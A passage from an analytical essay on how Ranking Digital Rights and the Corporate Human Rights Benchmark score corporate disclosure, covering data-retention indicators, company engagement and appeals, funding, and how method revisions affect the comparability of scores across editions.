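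Finally, RDR counts missing information against the company. If a company gives no retention period, researchers must assume that it never deletes the data. A company that publishes nothing gets zero anyway, so the rule matters when disclosure is incomplete. If a company gives periods for four of six types of data, researchers may not assume that the other two follow a similar schedule.

The assumption will sometimes be wrong, and in Britain it may even amount to assuming that the company is breaking the law. *How long should we keep personal information for?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that the law sets no fixed time limits but forbids organisations to keep personal information indefinitely "just in case". RDR's rule is best understood as putting the burden of explanation on the company, which knows the answer.

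RDR can deduct points even when the law prevents a company from disclosing information. Some laws, for example, prohibit companies from publishing exact figures on government demands. Researchers note the prohibition, but the company still loses the points, and RDR encourages it to lobby for better laws. A pre-2020 version of Ranking Digital Rights' *P6. Retention of user information* similarly warned that a company legally required to keep data would still lose points if it failed to meet all the elements. In its 2020 guidance, RDR dropped that warning and simply expects the company to tell users about the law. The softer rule is fairer because a company can usually describe a law that requires it to keep records, but it can't publish figures that the law requires it to keep secret.

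### Scoring a vague policy and a precise one

Indicator P6, on how long companies keep user information, illustrates these rules. Four of its nine elements apply only to companies that run a phone app store or a store of add-ons for voice assistants. That leaves five elements for most companies, each worth a fifth of the P6 score.

The vague example comes from a *Data retention policy* on Slack's developer website. The company promises to keep personal data only "for as long as reasonably necessary to fulfil the purposes we collected it for". It may keep the data longer if someone complains or it reasonably expects a dispute. To choose a period, it considers factors such as the amount, nature and sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from unauthorised use.

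An example of precise wording is the *data and document retention policy* of .IE, which manages Ireland's .ie internet addresses. Under the policy, .IE keeps the personal data of people who register an address until two years after the address is deleted. It keeps documents containing personal data for 30 days after a successful request and deletes them within seven days of a failed one.

The table scores only these passages, whereas RDR's researchers would read everything each organisation had published. "De-identified" information is data from which a company has removed names, account numbers and other identifying details.

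| P6 element | Policy on Slack's website | .IE's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How long the company keeps each type of information | No: 0 | Yes: 100 |
| 2. What de-identified information it keeps | No disclosure found: 0 | No disclosure found: 0 |
| 3. How it de-identifies information | No disclosure found: 0 | No disclosure found: 0 |
| 4. That it deletes all user information after the account ends | No: 0 | Yes: 100 |
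| 5. How soon it does so | No: 0 | Yes: 100 |
| Average | 0 | 60 |

The vague policy fails the first element because nobody could work out a date from it. Its list of factors only tells customers what the company will consider before it decides, though a lenient scorer might give "partial" for the list, which would raise the average to 10. The main promise closely resembles the legal test that the UK regulator describes, so a British customer who already knew the law would learn almost nothing from it. The period counts as indefinite under RDR's rule on silence.

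The score of 60 for .IE depends on some generous decisions. I counted deleting an address as ending an account, and I read "until two years after" as a promise to delete everything at that point. A stricter scorer could answer "partial" to the fourth element, and might do the same for the first if .IE turned out to collect information that these passages leave out, such as records of visits to its website. With both answers changed to "partial", the average would be 40. .IE earns nothing for the second and third elements because its statement on non-personal data covers records that contain no personal data, and does not describe how it strips identifying details from records that do.

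Some policies fall in between. *The data retention period is kept to the minimum necessary* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), an entry on a website that annotates companies' terms, quotes the policy of an association that keeps members' data for as long as they belong. After they leave, it deletes "all data that we no longer need within 30 days". The deadline is exact, but the association decides what it needs, so the fourth element would probably get "partial". The average would be between 30 and 50, depending on how strictly a scorer read the first and fifth elements.

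In the June 2026 edition, Ranking Digital Rights' scores for *P6. Retention of user information* were 70 for Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, 40 for Orange, 30 for Telenor, 20 for Vodafone, 10 for AT&T and 0 for the other six telecom companies. AT&T's 10 points come from a single "partial" for disclosing what de-identified information it keeps. Researchers found no disclosure on the other four elements. Those six companies could therefore overtake AT&T by publishing a retention period for every type of data they hold.

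### Clear descriptions of bad practice

The main objection to this kind of scoring is that a company can earn credit by clearly describing something harmful. Suppose a phone company keeps every customer's call records and location history for 20 years. It publishes that period for each type of data, explains what it de-identifies and how, and promises to delete everything 20 years after a customer leaves. On a literal reading of P6, it scores 100, while a competitor that deletes everything within a month but has never said so publicly scores 0.

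The cause is partly that some of RDR's elements ask whether a company clearly discloses *whether* it does something, while others ask whether it discloses *that* it does. P7, on users' control over their information, has both kinds. Four of its elements cover whether users can control the collection or inference of each type of information, and whether they can delete it. A fifth covers whether the company uses people's information to develop algorithms by default, "or not". A company can satisfy these five whatever its answers are. The other three require actual protections: the company must disclose that it gives users options to control the use of their data for targeted advertising and for developing algorithms, and that targeted advertising is off by default. A platform that gave users no control, and said so clearly for every type of data, could in principle satisfy five of the eight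 elements and score 62.5.

Elements that reward protection appear in most other parts of the index too. Companies earn credit for limiting what they collect and infer to what the service needs, for using data only for its original purpose, for not letting advertisers target specific individuals, and for committing to resist overbroad government demands. Indicator F11 has a single element, which gives credit to companies that do not require users to verify their identity with government identification or anything else that could reveal who they are offline. A company that does require this earns no credit for describing the requirement well.

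F9, on how telecommunications companies manage internet traffic, combines three approaches. One element covers a published commitment not to favour or block particular kinds of traffic. Another covers whether the company does so in practice, for instance by letting customers use certain apps without paying for the data. The last gives a company that does so some credit for clearly disclosing why. RDR notes that a company may publish a commitment to equal treatment of traffic and sell an offer that contradicts it, so for this indicator the researchers compare the commitment with what the company sells.

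Some clear statements of bad practice earn nothing. ToS;DR, a project that annotates terms of service, quotes a clause from the makers of the computer clean-up program CCleaner saying that in some circumstances "we may retain your personal data despite your requests for erasure". The fourth element of P6 requires the company to disclose that it deletes all user information after an account ends, and this clause discloses roughly the opposite. The same clause might earn partial credit on P7, which covers whether users can delete each type of information.

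RDR once rewarded protection more directly. In 2015 a few of its indicators had two routes to a score, including Ranking Digital Rights' *P7. Retention of user information*, the forerunner of today's P6. According to Ranking Digital Rights, a company that disclosed it did not retain user information got full marks. Otherwise it could earn at most 80%, by de-identifying the data, naming the types it kept, stating how long it kept them and deleting everything when accounts closed. RDR changed all such indicators to ordinary checklists for the 2017 index so that readers could understand the scoring more easily. The change also removed the index's clearest incentive for companies to keep less data.

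RDR's glossary also counts an opt-out as a form of control, meaning that a company may use a person's data until they tell it to stop. RDR acknowledges that many privacy advocates accept only an opt-in. The element on whether targeted advertising is off by default partly makes up for this lower standard, because a company with an opt-out earns credit for offering control but none for the default.

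On the 2025 data-handling theme, X came first of 14 platforms with 45%, while Apple came last on targeted advertising with 20%. These themes include some elements on protection, but most concern explanation. X's first place is therefore good evidence that it describes its data handling more fully than the others do, but weak evidence that users' data is safer there.

There is a good case for giving companies credit for frankly disclosing a bad practice. A published retention period of 20 years gives customers a reason to leave and regulators something to challenge, while "as long as reasonably necessary" is too vague for either purpose. To score the practice itself, RDR would have to decide how long companies should keep call records, location data and every other type of data, in countries with different laws. That would be a much larger project and easier to dispute. The objection still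 applies to the overall score, which combines credit for frankness with credit for protection. RDR publishes the answer to every element, so readers willing to go through them can separate the two.

The CHRB is less exposed to this problem because it usually includes the protective purpose in the element. To earn credit, a clothing company must describe what it does to avoid prices or short deadlines that undermine human rights, not just how it buys from suppliers. A company that describes an inadequate remedy could still get the same point as one that describes an excellent remedy, because the scorer only has to find the description.

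### Sensitive assessments

Under its G4 indicators, Ranking Digital Rights expects companies to disclose that they carry out human rights impact assessments and to explain what the process covers. It does not expect them to publish detailed results, since these may include sensitive information. A company that assesses the risks of operating under a repressive government, for example, might list the officials who put pressure on it or the local staff who resisted.

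The elements of G4a cover review by executives and outsiders, which risks the company assesses, whether it looks further when it finds a problem, and whether it repeats the assessment on a regular schedule. A company can get full marks without publishing any findings. RDR is stricter about government demands, where a company loses points for not publishing even if the law forbids publication. The rules differ because RDR can evaluate an assessment process without the findings, at least up to a point, but nothing can substitute for the number of demands.

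In 2025, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the three Chinese companies that Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) had assessed before, improved more than any others. RDR attributes this to greater transparency about governance, and reports that the three regularly assessed how government regulations and policies affect freedom of expression. Yet they scored only between 12% and 16% on the theme of government demands, which includes G4a. Readers can learn that the companies assess the effect of Chinese law on users' speech, but very little about what the government asks for or how often the companies comply. Outside checks on the assessments would help, which is presumably why RDR gives credit for such checks.

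The CHRB requires more. To meet one element, a company must disclose the results of its human rights risk and impact assessments, but it may aggregate them across its operations and locations. A mining company could report that it found problems with water at four of its 30 sites without naming the sites or the people who complained. This seems the better compromise for a company with enough sites to keep individual cases from being identified, though it would not help a company with one mine. It also matches the UN principle that companies should publish enough for outsiders to judge their response without endangering anyone.

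For its indicators on serious allegations, which it left out of the 2026 edition, the World Benchmarking Alliance may consider unpublished information case by case, where this is necessary to protect victims or where a court case makes the material confidential. It then discloses this in the results, so readers know that part of the score rests on evidence they cannot check.

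## How companies take part in their own scoring

Apart from a few sensitive cases, both benchmarks score only what a company has made public. A company therefore takes part in its own scoring mainly by pointing researchers to documents they missed or, where the timetable allows, by publishing new ones.

### An RDR edition, step by step

Before research begins, RDR writes to every company it plans to rank, describing the process and the timetable. It also announces the cutoff date well in advance. It then follows the seven steps set out in its *Methods & Standards*. The team is small. RDR's *Acknowledgments* (2025) lists five staff, four research fellows and four contributing researchers for the 2025 edition, plus a partner organisation, Open MIC.

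Suppose RDR is scoring an invented platform with a single service on how long it keeps each type of user information, the first element of P6. In step 1, a researcher collects the platform's policies in the language of its home market, finds nothing about retention and answers "no disclosure found". In step 2, a second researcher checks that answer, finds a help page that gives a retention period for messages only, and proposes "partial". In step 3, RDR's staff compare the two answers and settle on "partial". In step 4, the first horizontal review, staff check that other platforms with similarly incomplete disclosure also got "partial".

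The company first sees its initial results at step 5. It can send written comments and more source documents until a deadline, and RDR often holds a call or meeting where the company can ask about the method as well as its scores. The invented platform might point to another help page that covers all its other types of data. If staff agree that the two pages together meet the element, the answer becomes "yes". That adds 10 points to the company's P6 score but only about 0.2 to its total, so a company needs many such corrections to move up the ranking.

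Step 6 is a second horizontal review, in which staff go through all the companies again to look for inconsistencies that feedback may have introduced. For example, after accepting a help page from one platform, they may have read the element more generously for that company than for a rival that never wrote back. In step 7 they calculate the final scores.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) says that researchers did most of the work on its first edition in June and July 2015, and that the cutoff was 1 October, a month before publication. A company that received its initial results before October could still publish something new and get credit for it. RDR now says that its staff capture and file the policies in force on the cutoff date and then evaluate them. That seems to leave companies only able to point out what the researchers overlooked.

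### Why a private explanation earns nothing

RDR changes a score only when a public document supports the change. In 2015 it used any other feedback as background for its written report. A privacy officer could tell RDR on a call that the company deletes location data after 30 days, and even share the internal instructions to engineers, without raising the company's score.

The best argument for counting only public evidence is that anyone can check the result. A journalist or a rival company can open the same page, read the element and decide whether "partial" was fair. RDR's staff also cannot audit internal documents, and a company would choose which ones to show them. If private evidence counted, the scores would depend on trust between RDR and the companies, which is close to the arrangement at the Global Network Initiative that RDR's founder wanted to get away from. Graders of AI developers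 have sometimes also accepted survey answers and reports that companies wrote at their request.

The rule also gives companies a reason to publish. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark adopted its version partly for this purpose, in line with the UN's "know and show" standard, and there is some evidence that it works. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2019) reported large score gains among mining, oil and gas companies and attributed some of the gains to companies disclosing things they were already doing. Those companies had not necessarily changed how they treated anyone, but outsiders could now hold them to what they had published.

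One objection to scoring companies on what they disclose is that good private practice goes unseen. The CHRB warns in the small print of its results that a zero on an indicator does not necessarily mean bad practice, only that its researchers could not find the information. Few people who see a company near the bottom of a ranking will read that warning. Some companies told the CHRB that they "do more than they say". It replied that others "say more than they do", and advised companies that disclose little to copy high scorers, who had not suffered from being more open. This only partly answers the objection, because companies with good practices to describe are the least likely to suffer from describing them.

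*Holding the "sovereigns of cyberspace" accountable* (MacKinnon, 2015) responds to critics who complained that the first RDR index ignored what happened inside the "black box". MacKinnon called the index "a diagnostic test, not a certification tool" and said that investigations of hidden practice, such as those by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, were also vital. She argued that disclosure is the least society should demand, and that without it, companies are much harder to hold to account. This justifies scoring disclosure, provided that nobody treats the score as a verdict on conduct. Scoring disclosure can also work in a company's favour. In 2015 only one of RDR's 31 indicators took press reports into account, so a newspaper could expose a company for breaking its privacy policy without affecting its score for that policy.

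### When a company disputes its score

After RDR's 2022 ranking of platforms, the campaign group Access Now wrote to all 14 companies, asking each for one improvement. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now, Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements* (2022) records that six had replied by early September and that only Meta questioned the findings. Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (2022) publicly answered Meta's four objections.

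Meta argued that some of RDR's standards were unattainable. RDR pointed out that in 2015 none of the ranked companies had published data on the content and accounts they restricted for breaking their own rules, but that by 2022 companies that did not were becoming the exception. Meta also thought it deserved more credit for its commitment to human rights in developing AI. In its policy, Meta stated that human rights "guide" this work and that it recognised the importance of the OECD's AI principles. RDR fairly applied its rules in treating this as an implied commitment, worth partial credit, and invited Meta to make an explicit one.

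Meta made a stronger objection, that it got no points for publishing the results of its human rights impact assessments. RDR conceded that its indicators focus on the assessment process, but replied that Meta had been less open about targeted advertising and algorithms, and that human rights groups had criticised how little it had shared from its assessment of India. Those criticisms are reasonable, but they do not explain why publishing findings should earn no points.

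Meta asked why RDR held private messaging services to the same standards as social media. RDR answered that Messenger was not encrypted at the time, and that even an encrypted service such as WhatsApp could explain how it automatically filters content and restricts accounts.

RDR stood by the scores. It was judging a complaint against its own work, and Meta could not appeal to an outside body, although both sides' arguments were public. In its reply, Meta also announced plans to publish data on posts that governments had flagged under Meta's rules, and to notify users when it removed content for allegedly breaking the law. RDR had asked for both measures for years.

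### The cutoff date and X's late report

A document also has to be public before the cutoff to count, and the cutoff for RDR's 2025 edition was in August 2024. RDR found that X had published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, only a short blog post in April 2023 with a few figures on content it had restricted. X published a full report in September 2024, too late to count, and its total score fell by 14.62 points, the largest drop in the index's history.

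X would probably have lost points anyway, because Ranking Digital Rights also attributed the drop to X's silence on who oversees human rights and how it consults outside groups. A report on content removal and government requests would not normally cover those topics. But the report might have recovered some of the points X lost for publishing no data on government demands for user information.

RDR's fixed deadline lets it compare all the companies as they stood at the same time. Excluding X's report still looks harsh, because it missed the deadline by a few weeks and the finished index, which mentions a court ruling from April 2025, came out at least seven months after the report. But if RDR had accepted the report, it would in fairness have had to search again for anything the other 13 companies had published since August, and then for anything they published during that search. X also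 knew the date in advance. Companies can take documents down, and X had removed many of the reports it had published since 2011, so RDR's filed copies let it show what was public when it did the scoring.

RDR mentioned the late report in its summary and in a footnote to the score changes, so careful readers would know about it. Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative that assesses large greenhouse gas emitters, has a more systematic solution. Its *Company Review and Redress Process* provides for a "Notes" section on each company's online profile, where disclosures made between editions can appear as unassessed information. Climate Action 100+ also tells companies why it accepted or rejected their challenges. RDR left three years between its last two full rankings of platforms, and a similar "Notes" section would keep the older scores from misleading people without reopening them.

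### The CHRB's procedure

The CHRB's 2020 method gave companies more chances to publish. In the first disclosure phase, companies could alert researchers to new documents or post statements on the CHRB's public Disclosure Platform. Researchers then sent each company a draft scorecard with any outstanding questions. In a second disclosure phase, the company could dispute the draft and submit documents that had not been public when the first phase ended. The researchers reviewed these before finalising the score.

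A company could read its draft assessment, notice that it lacked a statement on an issue such as complaints from local communities, publish one and gain the points in the same edition. This is a stronger incentive than RDR's because a manager can show the board which statement is missing and how many points it would earn, and doesn't have to wait years for the reward. But it also makes it easier for companies to write statements only for the scorers. A statement on the Disclosure Platform was technically public, but a garment worker in Bangladesh was unlikely to look for it there. RDR's rule that users must be able to find a policy easily would exclude most such statements.

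Under the simpler current procedure, the World Benchmarking Alliance emails companies the scope and timetable, puts each draft on a secure online portal, and sends reminders, according to its *Company engagement process*. Its *Benchmarking process* states that at least two people review each data point. For the 2026 results, companies could comment between July and November 2025.

Companies could also appeal after publication, until 13 February 2026. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Appeals process for the 2026 benchmark results* required them to name the disputed indicators or elements, supply evidence, and argue that researchers had either overlooked public information or miscalculated the score. The Alliance would decide whether to take up an appeal and give its reasons. A company that had not responded to the draft could not appeal and had to wait for the next edition. This rule encourages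 companies to reply on time, but if researchers make a mistake about a company that did not reply, readers as well as the company are left with the wrong score.

### Do companies that respond score higher?

Participation has been patchy. A trade commentary reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CHRB* estimated that about half of the companies engaged with the first edition in 2017. White & Case's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2019 Rankings* (2020) put the share at two-thirds for 2019. The CHRB's own list for that year has fewer, about 117 of roughly 200 companies, probably because it leaves out those that made contact informally. Its list for 2020 has about 135 of 229 (Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, 2020), so the share on both lists is just under 60%. Only six of the 30 car makers, which were new in 2020, took part formally.

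The Alliance now counts a company as engaged if it opens the portal, even without sending comments. In 2020 a company had to do something more active, such as sending documents, joining a call or attending a webinar, so a higher engagement figure in future would not necessarily mean that more companies were taking an interest.

The CHRB reported in 2019 that companies that engaged with it scored three times as high as the others and improved three times as fast, although it gives no points for engaging. The 2020 results for makers of information and communications technology show a similar pattern. The table shows averages of the published scores, which are out of 26. The last column omits three companies that had no 2019 score.

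| Contact with the CHRB | Companies | Average score, 2020 | Average change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 34 | 9.1 | +2.4 |
| None | 10 | 3.7 | +0.4 |

This does not show that engaging raises scores. A company with a human rights team is more likely to answer the CHRB's emails and also more likely to have policies worth scoring. The CHRB suggests that companies engage because they already want to improve. Engagement alone is not enough. Starbucks and Phillips 66 were on the 2020 list of engaged companies, but both had scored under 10% in 2019 and neither improved on any of the 13 indicators used in 2020.

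The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024), which looks back over five editions of the benchmark, reports that 90% of the fastest improvers had answered researchers' queries at least twice. This figure alone doesn't show that answering is linked to faster improvement, since slower companies may have answered just as often. The report also found that companies improved 15% faster if investors had approached them through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. This suggests that a scorer's questions are not the only outside pressure on companies, although investors may have picked companies that were ready to change.

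Some of the gap probably comes from the exchange itself. Companies have good reason to point out documents the scorers missed but little reason to report a "yes" they didn't deserve, so feedback mostly corrects errors that lowered a score, and only for the companies that reply. Companies also learn from these exchanges how the scorers interpret each requirement. The CHRB considers this a benefit because it helps companies understand the criteria and learn from others, though it discourages engaging "for the sake of engaging".

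This should favour companies with more staff, because somebody has to go through a long draft and find a document for each disputed answer. The CHRB thanked individuals who had made considerable efforts to do so. But the Alliance's 2024 analysis found no meaningful link between how fast a company improved and its revenue or number of employees. That is good evidence against a simple size advantage, at least among very large companies. All of them could afford someone to do this work, which might not be true of a firm with 50 employees.

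The Institute for Human Rights and Business, one of the CHRB's founders, has insisted that companies do not need to take part. When the retailer Macy's told the *Financial Times* that it had been unable to participate in an earlier edition, the institute welcomed its openness to another discussion, but replied that meeting international standards matters more and would raise any company's score. That is true if the company publishes what it does and the researchers find it. Macy's appears on the lists of engaged companies for 2019 and 2020.

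### Who pays

Scorers who talk to companies this much need to be financially independent of them. RDR takes no money from companies it ranks or might rank or, according to its *Donate* page, from their competitors. Its 2026 fundraising appeal ruled out all corporate money. The 2025 edition had three main funders: the Ford Foundation, Democracy Fund and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder. While RDR was at New America, it paid New America for office space and administration, and it stated that New America's board and chief executive had no part in choosing or scoring companies.

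These rules do not cover governments. RDR's funding page from that period lists the US State Department's human rights bureau as a funder, and RDR's indicators score how companies handle government demands, including US demands. Nothing suggests that the money affected the scores, but a full account of RDR's independence has to include this funding.

The CHRB had a closer relationship with business. In 2019 it thanked its investor members for funding, along with the Aviva Foundation and the governments of Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Investors want reliable information about companies, but they may also own shares in the companies being scored. Devex's *World Benchmarking Alliance aims to push businesses to do good* reported at the Alliance's launch that the insurer Aviva had helped found and fund it. The Alliance's wider programme covers the financial industry. The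 Alliance's *Fair use donation* now describes governments and foundations as its main sources of funding, alongside a donation scheme for organisations that use its work. Scored companies also use that work as a guide to what to improve, so the Alliance would have to exclude them from the scheme to match RDR's rule.

Even when a benchmark refuses corporate money, a company can use the exchange to learn which statements earn points, publish them, and then advertise its better score as proof of good conduct. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) refused to facilitate this "transparency washing" in its 2026 statement. Refusing corporate money also makes it harder to fund the work when other funding is shrinking, and RDR now asks the public for donations to keep producing its rankings.

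## How the methods are revised and whether scores stay comparable

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) gave the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica 57 points out of 100 in 2019. Telefónica scored 57 again in June 2026, according to Ranking Digital Rights (2026). The equal scores do not show that the company made no progress, because the 2019 score covered 35 indicators and the 2026 score covers 58. Many of the added indicators concern algorithms and targeted advertising, which RDR had barely examined before.

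Scores from two editions are comparable if the difference between them shows how a company has changed. Keeping the method fixed is the easiest way to ensure this, but a fixed method goes out of date. In 2019 Google scored 61 and Facebook 57, near the top of RDR's ranking of internet companies. A year later RDR added questions about algorithms and advertising and found that both companies disclosed little about either. The old scores had been flattering because they left out much of how these companies make money. The new questions fixed that, but readers could no longer compare the new totals with the old ones.

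### RDR's early editions

RDR's 2015 index scored its indicators in several ways. Some had a checklist, others had a single yes-or-no question or a set of preset answers, and a few used the two-route scoring described above. In 2017 RDR moved every indicator to the same format of elements and answers. It also went from 31 indicators to 35 and from 16 companies to 22, and began to cover phone software and app stores. Because so much changed at once, RDR promised only to give readers enough context to gauge how companies had changed since 2015. It said later revisions would be narrower so that results would stay comparable from year to year.

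RDR kept that promise for two editions. In 2018 it applied the same method to the same 22 companies, so scores could be compared directly with the previous edition's. In 2019 it changed two of the 35 indicators, mainly to introduce basic expectations about the risks of algorithms and targeted advertising. Ranking Digital Rights' *Year-on-year comparison 2019* treats these changes as small enough that companies' 2019 scores can be compared with their 2018 scores.

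### The 2020 expansion

RDR began a much larger revision in January 2019. It published draft indicators on advertising and algorithms that October, after nearly a year of research and comments from more than 90 experts. It then piloted them on some American platforms and European telecommunications companies, as described in RDR's *Transparency and Accountability Standards for Online Platforms* (2020). In April 2020 it released a redline, a copy of the whole method with every proposed change marked, and invited comments. It published the final version in June.

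The new method had 58 indicators. RDR's later history of its method gives the increase as 58%, but it was 66%. Adding so many indicators would normally mean renumbering the old ones. If RDR had put a new indicator after F1, for example, the old F2 would have become F3, and anyone following F2 over time would have needed a conversion table.

RDR avoided this by grouping indicators on related subjects into "families" that share a number. The old G6, on how users can seek remedy, became G6a, and G6b is a new indicator on how platforms handle appeals against content decisions. F1a still covers terms of service, while F1b, F1c and F1d cover policies on advertising content, ad targeting and algorithms. The 58 indicators use only 37 numbers, two more than in 2019. The new numbers are F12, on systems that recommend and rank content, and F13, on automated accounts (bots).

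Grouping indicators into families keeps the numbering stable but does not always preserve the old indicator. Ranking Digital Rights' *Summary of revisions to the final 2020 Corporate Accountability Index methodology* (2020) distinguishes structural changes, which rearrange questions without altering the standard, from substantive ones. G6a is the same as the old G6, so their scores are directly comparable. RDR split the old F5 into government demands and private requests, so neither new score is directly comparable with the old one. It also split G4, on risk assessment, into five indicators and added questions about discrimination to each.

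Even a purely structural change can affect a company's total score. Risk assessment went from one of 35 indicators (about 3%) to five of 58 (about 9%). A company with weak risk assessments could therefore lose points simply because the subject made up more of the index.

To separate the effects of its revised methods from changes in the companies, Ranking Digital Rights removed every new or revised element and compared the rest with the 2019 answers. Its *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* reports that 22 of the 24 companies improved on the comparable questions, and only Google and AT&T declined. But most companies' total scores fell, and the new indicators lowered scores by five points on average.

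Suppose an invented company averaged 60 on 35 indicators in one year. The next year it improves to 63 on those, but averages 10 on 23 new ones. Its total is now:

(35 × 63 + 23 × 10) ÷ 58 = 42

A newspaper that printed only the totals would report an 18-point collapse at a company that had become slightly more open.

Facebook's total fell by more than 11 points although it improved on the comparable questions. Google's total fell by more than 13, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021). Part of Google's drop reflected a worse policy, because it had started requiring some app developers to provide government identification, which makes it harder for activists in repressive countries to stay anonymous. Readers needed the separate comparison of the comparable questions to tell the two cases apart.

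The new indicators also changed the ranking. Twitter rose from fifth among internet companies in 2019 to first in 2020, partly because it did relatively well on those about expression. Its rise was evidence that it disclosed more than its rivals on a wider range of subjects, but not that it had overtaken them by improving. Ranks are therefore even harder to compare across a revision than scores.

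Answers to a single question are easier to compare across years than total scores. Ranking Digital Rights found that the share of companies explaining how they handled data breaches rose from 14% (3 of 22) in 2017, when it first covered the subject, to 50% (13 of 26) in 2020. New indicators elsewhere in the index do not affect these figures, though the change in companies might.

### When the questions stay the same

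RDR reused its 2020 indicators for the 2022 platform ranking, but it added and dropped some of the services it examined. RDR's *How did digital platforms scores change since last year?* corrects for these differences before comparing the two editions. Thirteen of the 14 companies improved, and Google declined again.

One cause of Google's decline shows that a score can fall when neither the questions nor the company's conduct has changed. Google had described its encryption of Gmail and Google Drive in a blog post but never in a formal policy. By 2022 the post was too old to count under RDR's rules, so Google lost the credit. RDR had a reason for this, since an old blog post is weak evidence of what a company does now. But a reader who saw only the lower encryption score might have thought that Google had weakened its encryption.

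Guidance on how to judge answers can also change. RDR kept the same indicators for its 2025 edition but refined this guidance, so it re-scored a few answers from 2022.

Suppose that in 2022 a researcher gave a platform a "yes" for a help page on how long it keeps each type of data, and that by 2025 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has decided such pages are too vague and deserve only "partial". The platform's P6 score would drop by 10 points even though the page has not changed. If RDR also changes the 2022 answer to "partial", the comparison correctly shows no movement. RDR states in a footnote that these adjustments do not reflect any change in the companies' policies. It does not list the answers it changed, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the corrections favoured any company.

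Re-scoring cannot make ranks comparable when the list of companies changes. RDR added ByteDance and dropped Yahoo in 2025, and dropping Yahoo was enough to move every company that had been below it up a place. The change in the list does not by itself explain X's fall from first place to seventh, because X's score also fell on questions that RDR had asked in both years.

### The CHRB's changing editions

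Each edition of the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has differed from the one before in its questions, its companies or both.

| Edition | Companies | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 98 in three industries | First ranking, after the 2016 pilot method |
| 2018 | About 100 | Revised requirements and scoring |
| 2019 | 200 | Added makers of information and communications technology (ICT) |
| 2020 | 229 | Added car makers; used only 13 core indicators for most industries |
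| 2022 | 129 in three industries | Revised method with more attention to actual performance |
| 2023 | Apparel and extractives only | Same method, applied to the other two industries |
| 2026 | 105 | Yes-or-no scoring; two of the seven areas left out |

The early revisions mostly fixed problems in the existing method. The law firm Foley Hoag reported that the 2018 version was meant to clarify requirements, remove repetition, fix problems with the scoring of serious allegations and follow the UN Guiding Principles more closely. The next major version, published in September 2021 after a year-long review, added subjects such as recruitment fees, which can leave migrant workers in debt to whoever hired them.

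In its 2024 method, the World Benchmarking Alliance simplified the scoring and rearranged the indicators. It merged six indicators on forced labour into two and removed the separate indicator on consulting affected people, because other indicators now covered consultation. It also moved three indicators, including the one on purchasing, from the area on specific practices to the one on embedding respect for human rights. A company's "embedding" scores from 2023 and 2026 are therefore based on different sets of indicators, even though the area has the same name.

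To compare scores over time, the World Benchmarking Alliance discarded the 2017 results because the research process and method changed too much afterwards. It selected 96 elements that stayed highly comparable from 2018 to 2023, and compared each company's first assessment with its latest because it had added companies gradually and had not scored every industry in every edition. By this measure, 64% of companies improved, but a third of all companies improved by only 10 percentage points or less.

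This is a careful way to repair a broken series, but it measures companies over different lengths of time. Because the table uses the longest possible period for each industry and some companies joined later, the true yearly gains may be somewhat higher.

| Industry | First and latest edition | Average gain, in percentage points | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and agricultural products | 2018–2022 | 7 | 1.8 |
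| Apparel | 2018–2023 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Extractives | 2018–2023 | 6 | 1.2 |
| ICT manufacturing | 2019–2022 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Car manufacturing | 2020–2022 | About 4 | About 2 |

The Alliance described clothing companies and car makers as lagging, though it noted that car makers had much less time. Car makers improved more than twice as much per year as clothing companies. They also improved more per year than food companies, which the Alliance placed among the most improved.

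### What the 2026 selection does to the averages

The World Benchmarking Alliance called its shortened 2026 method "a strategic and temporary adaptation to current operational realities". It dropped the areas on specific practices and serious allegations and assessed only 105 companies. Both decisions affect the scores, but the limit of 105 companies affects them more.

A rough calculation suggests that dropping the two areas hardly changes the average, because the weakest and strongest areas roughly cancel out. Companies had met 15% of the requirements on specific practices, the lowest figure for any area. They had done best on serious allegations, where the 2019 average reported by White & Case was 8.6 out of 20, or 43%. Combining that 2019 figure with the Alliance's averages for the other six areas gives a total of 28.4 under the full weights and 28.0 under the 2026 weights.

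They may not cancel out for an individual company. A company that scores 30 in each of the five remaining areas and zero in the other two would get 18 under the full method and 30 under the shortened one. It would gain 12 points because the benchmark no longer covered its handling of wages, child labour and accusations of abuse.

The choice of companies had a more predictable effect, because it removed most of the low scores. The Alliance chose companies that it had assessed before and that ranked in the top 20 of their industry on a separate set of basic social indicators. This gave it a record of each company's past results and let it concentrate on companies that could serve as examples to others.

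The 2019 results give an idea of how much this matters. The average of 200 companies was 24%, and the sustainability news site edie reported that 105 of them scored below 20%. (That this is also the number of companies in the 2026 edition is a coincidence.) If the CHRB had dropped those 105 and kept the other 95, the average would have risen to more than 28%, even if every dropped company had scored just under 20%. If the dropped companies had averaged a more plausible 10%, the average of the rest would have been:

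(200 × 24 − 105 × 10) ÷ 95 = 39.5

This is a gain of more than 15 points without any company changing a policy. The 2026 rule was different, so its effect will differ in size, but it works in the same direction.

The effect probably also varies by industry. Over the years the CHRB had assessed 63 extractive companies and 33 car makers, so a top-20 rule keeps about a third of the extractive companies and three-fifths of the car makers. Because the rule is less selective for car makers, a gap between the two industries in 2026 might come partly from the selection.

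These points affect how to read the 2026 scores on human rights due diligence. Cole gives averages of 34.1 for American companies and 51.8 for those based in five European countries. In the Alliance's series up to 2023, companies met about a quarter of the requirements on due diligence. These figures do not show that due diligence has improved by at least nine points, because the earlier figure includes the weaker companies and rests on different elements. The fair test would compare the same 105 companies on only the elements common to both editions. Even that would cover only companies that were already ahead, so it would not show whether the others had caught up.

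### The price of keeping scores comparable

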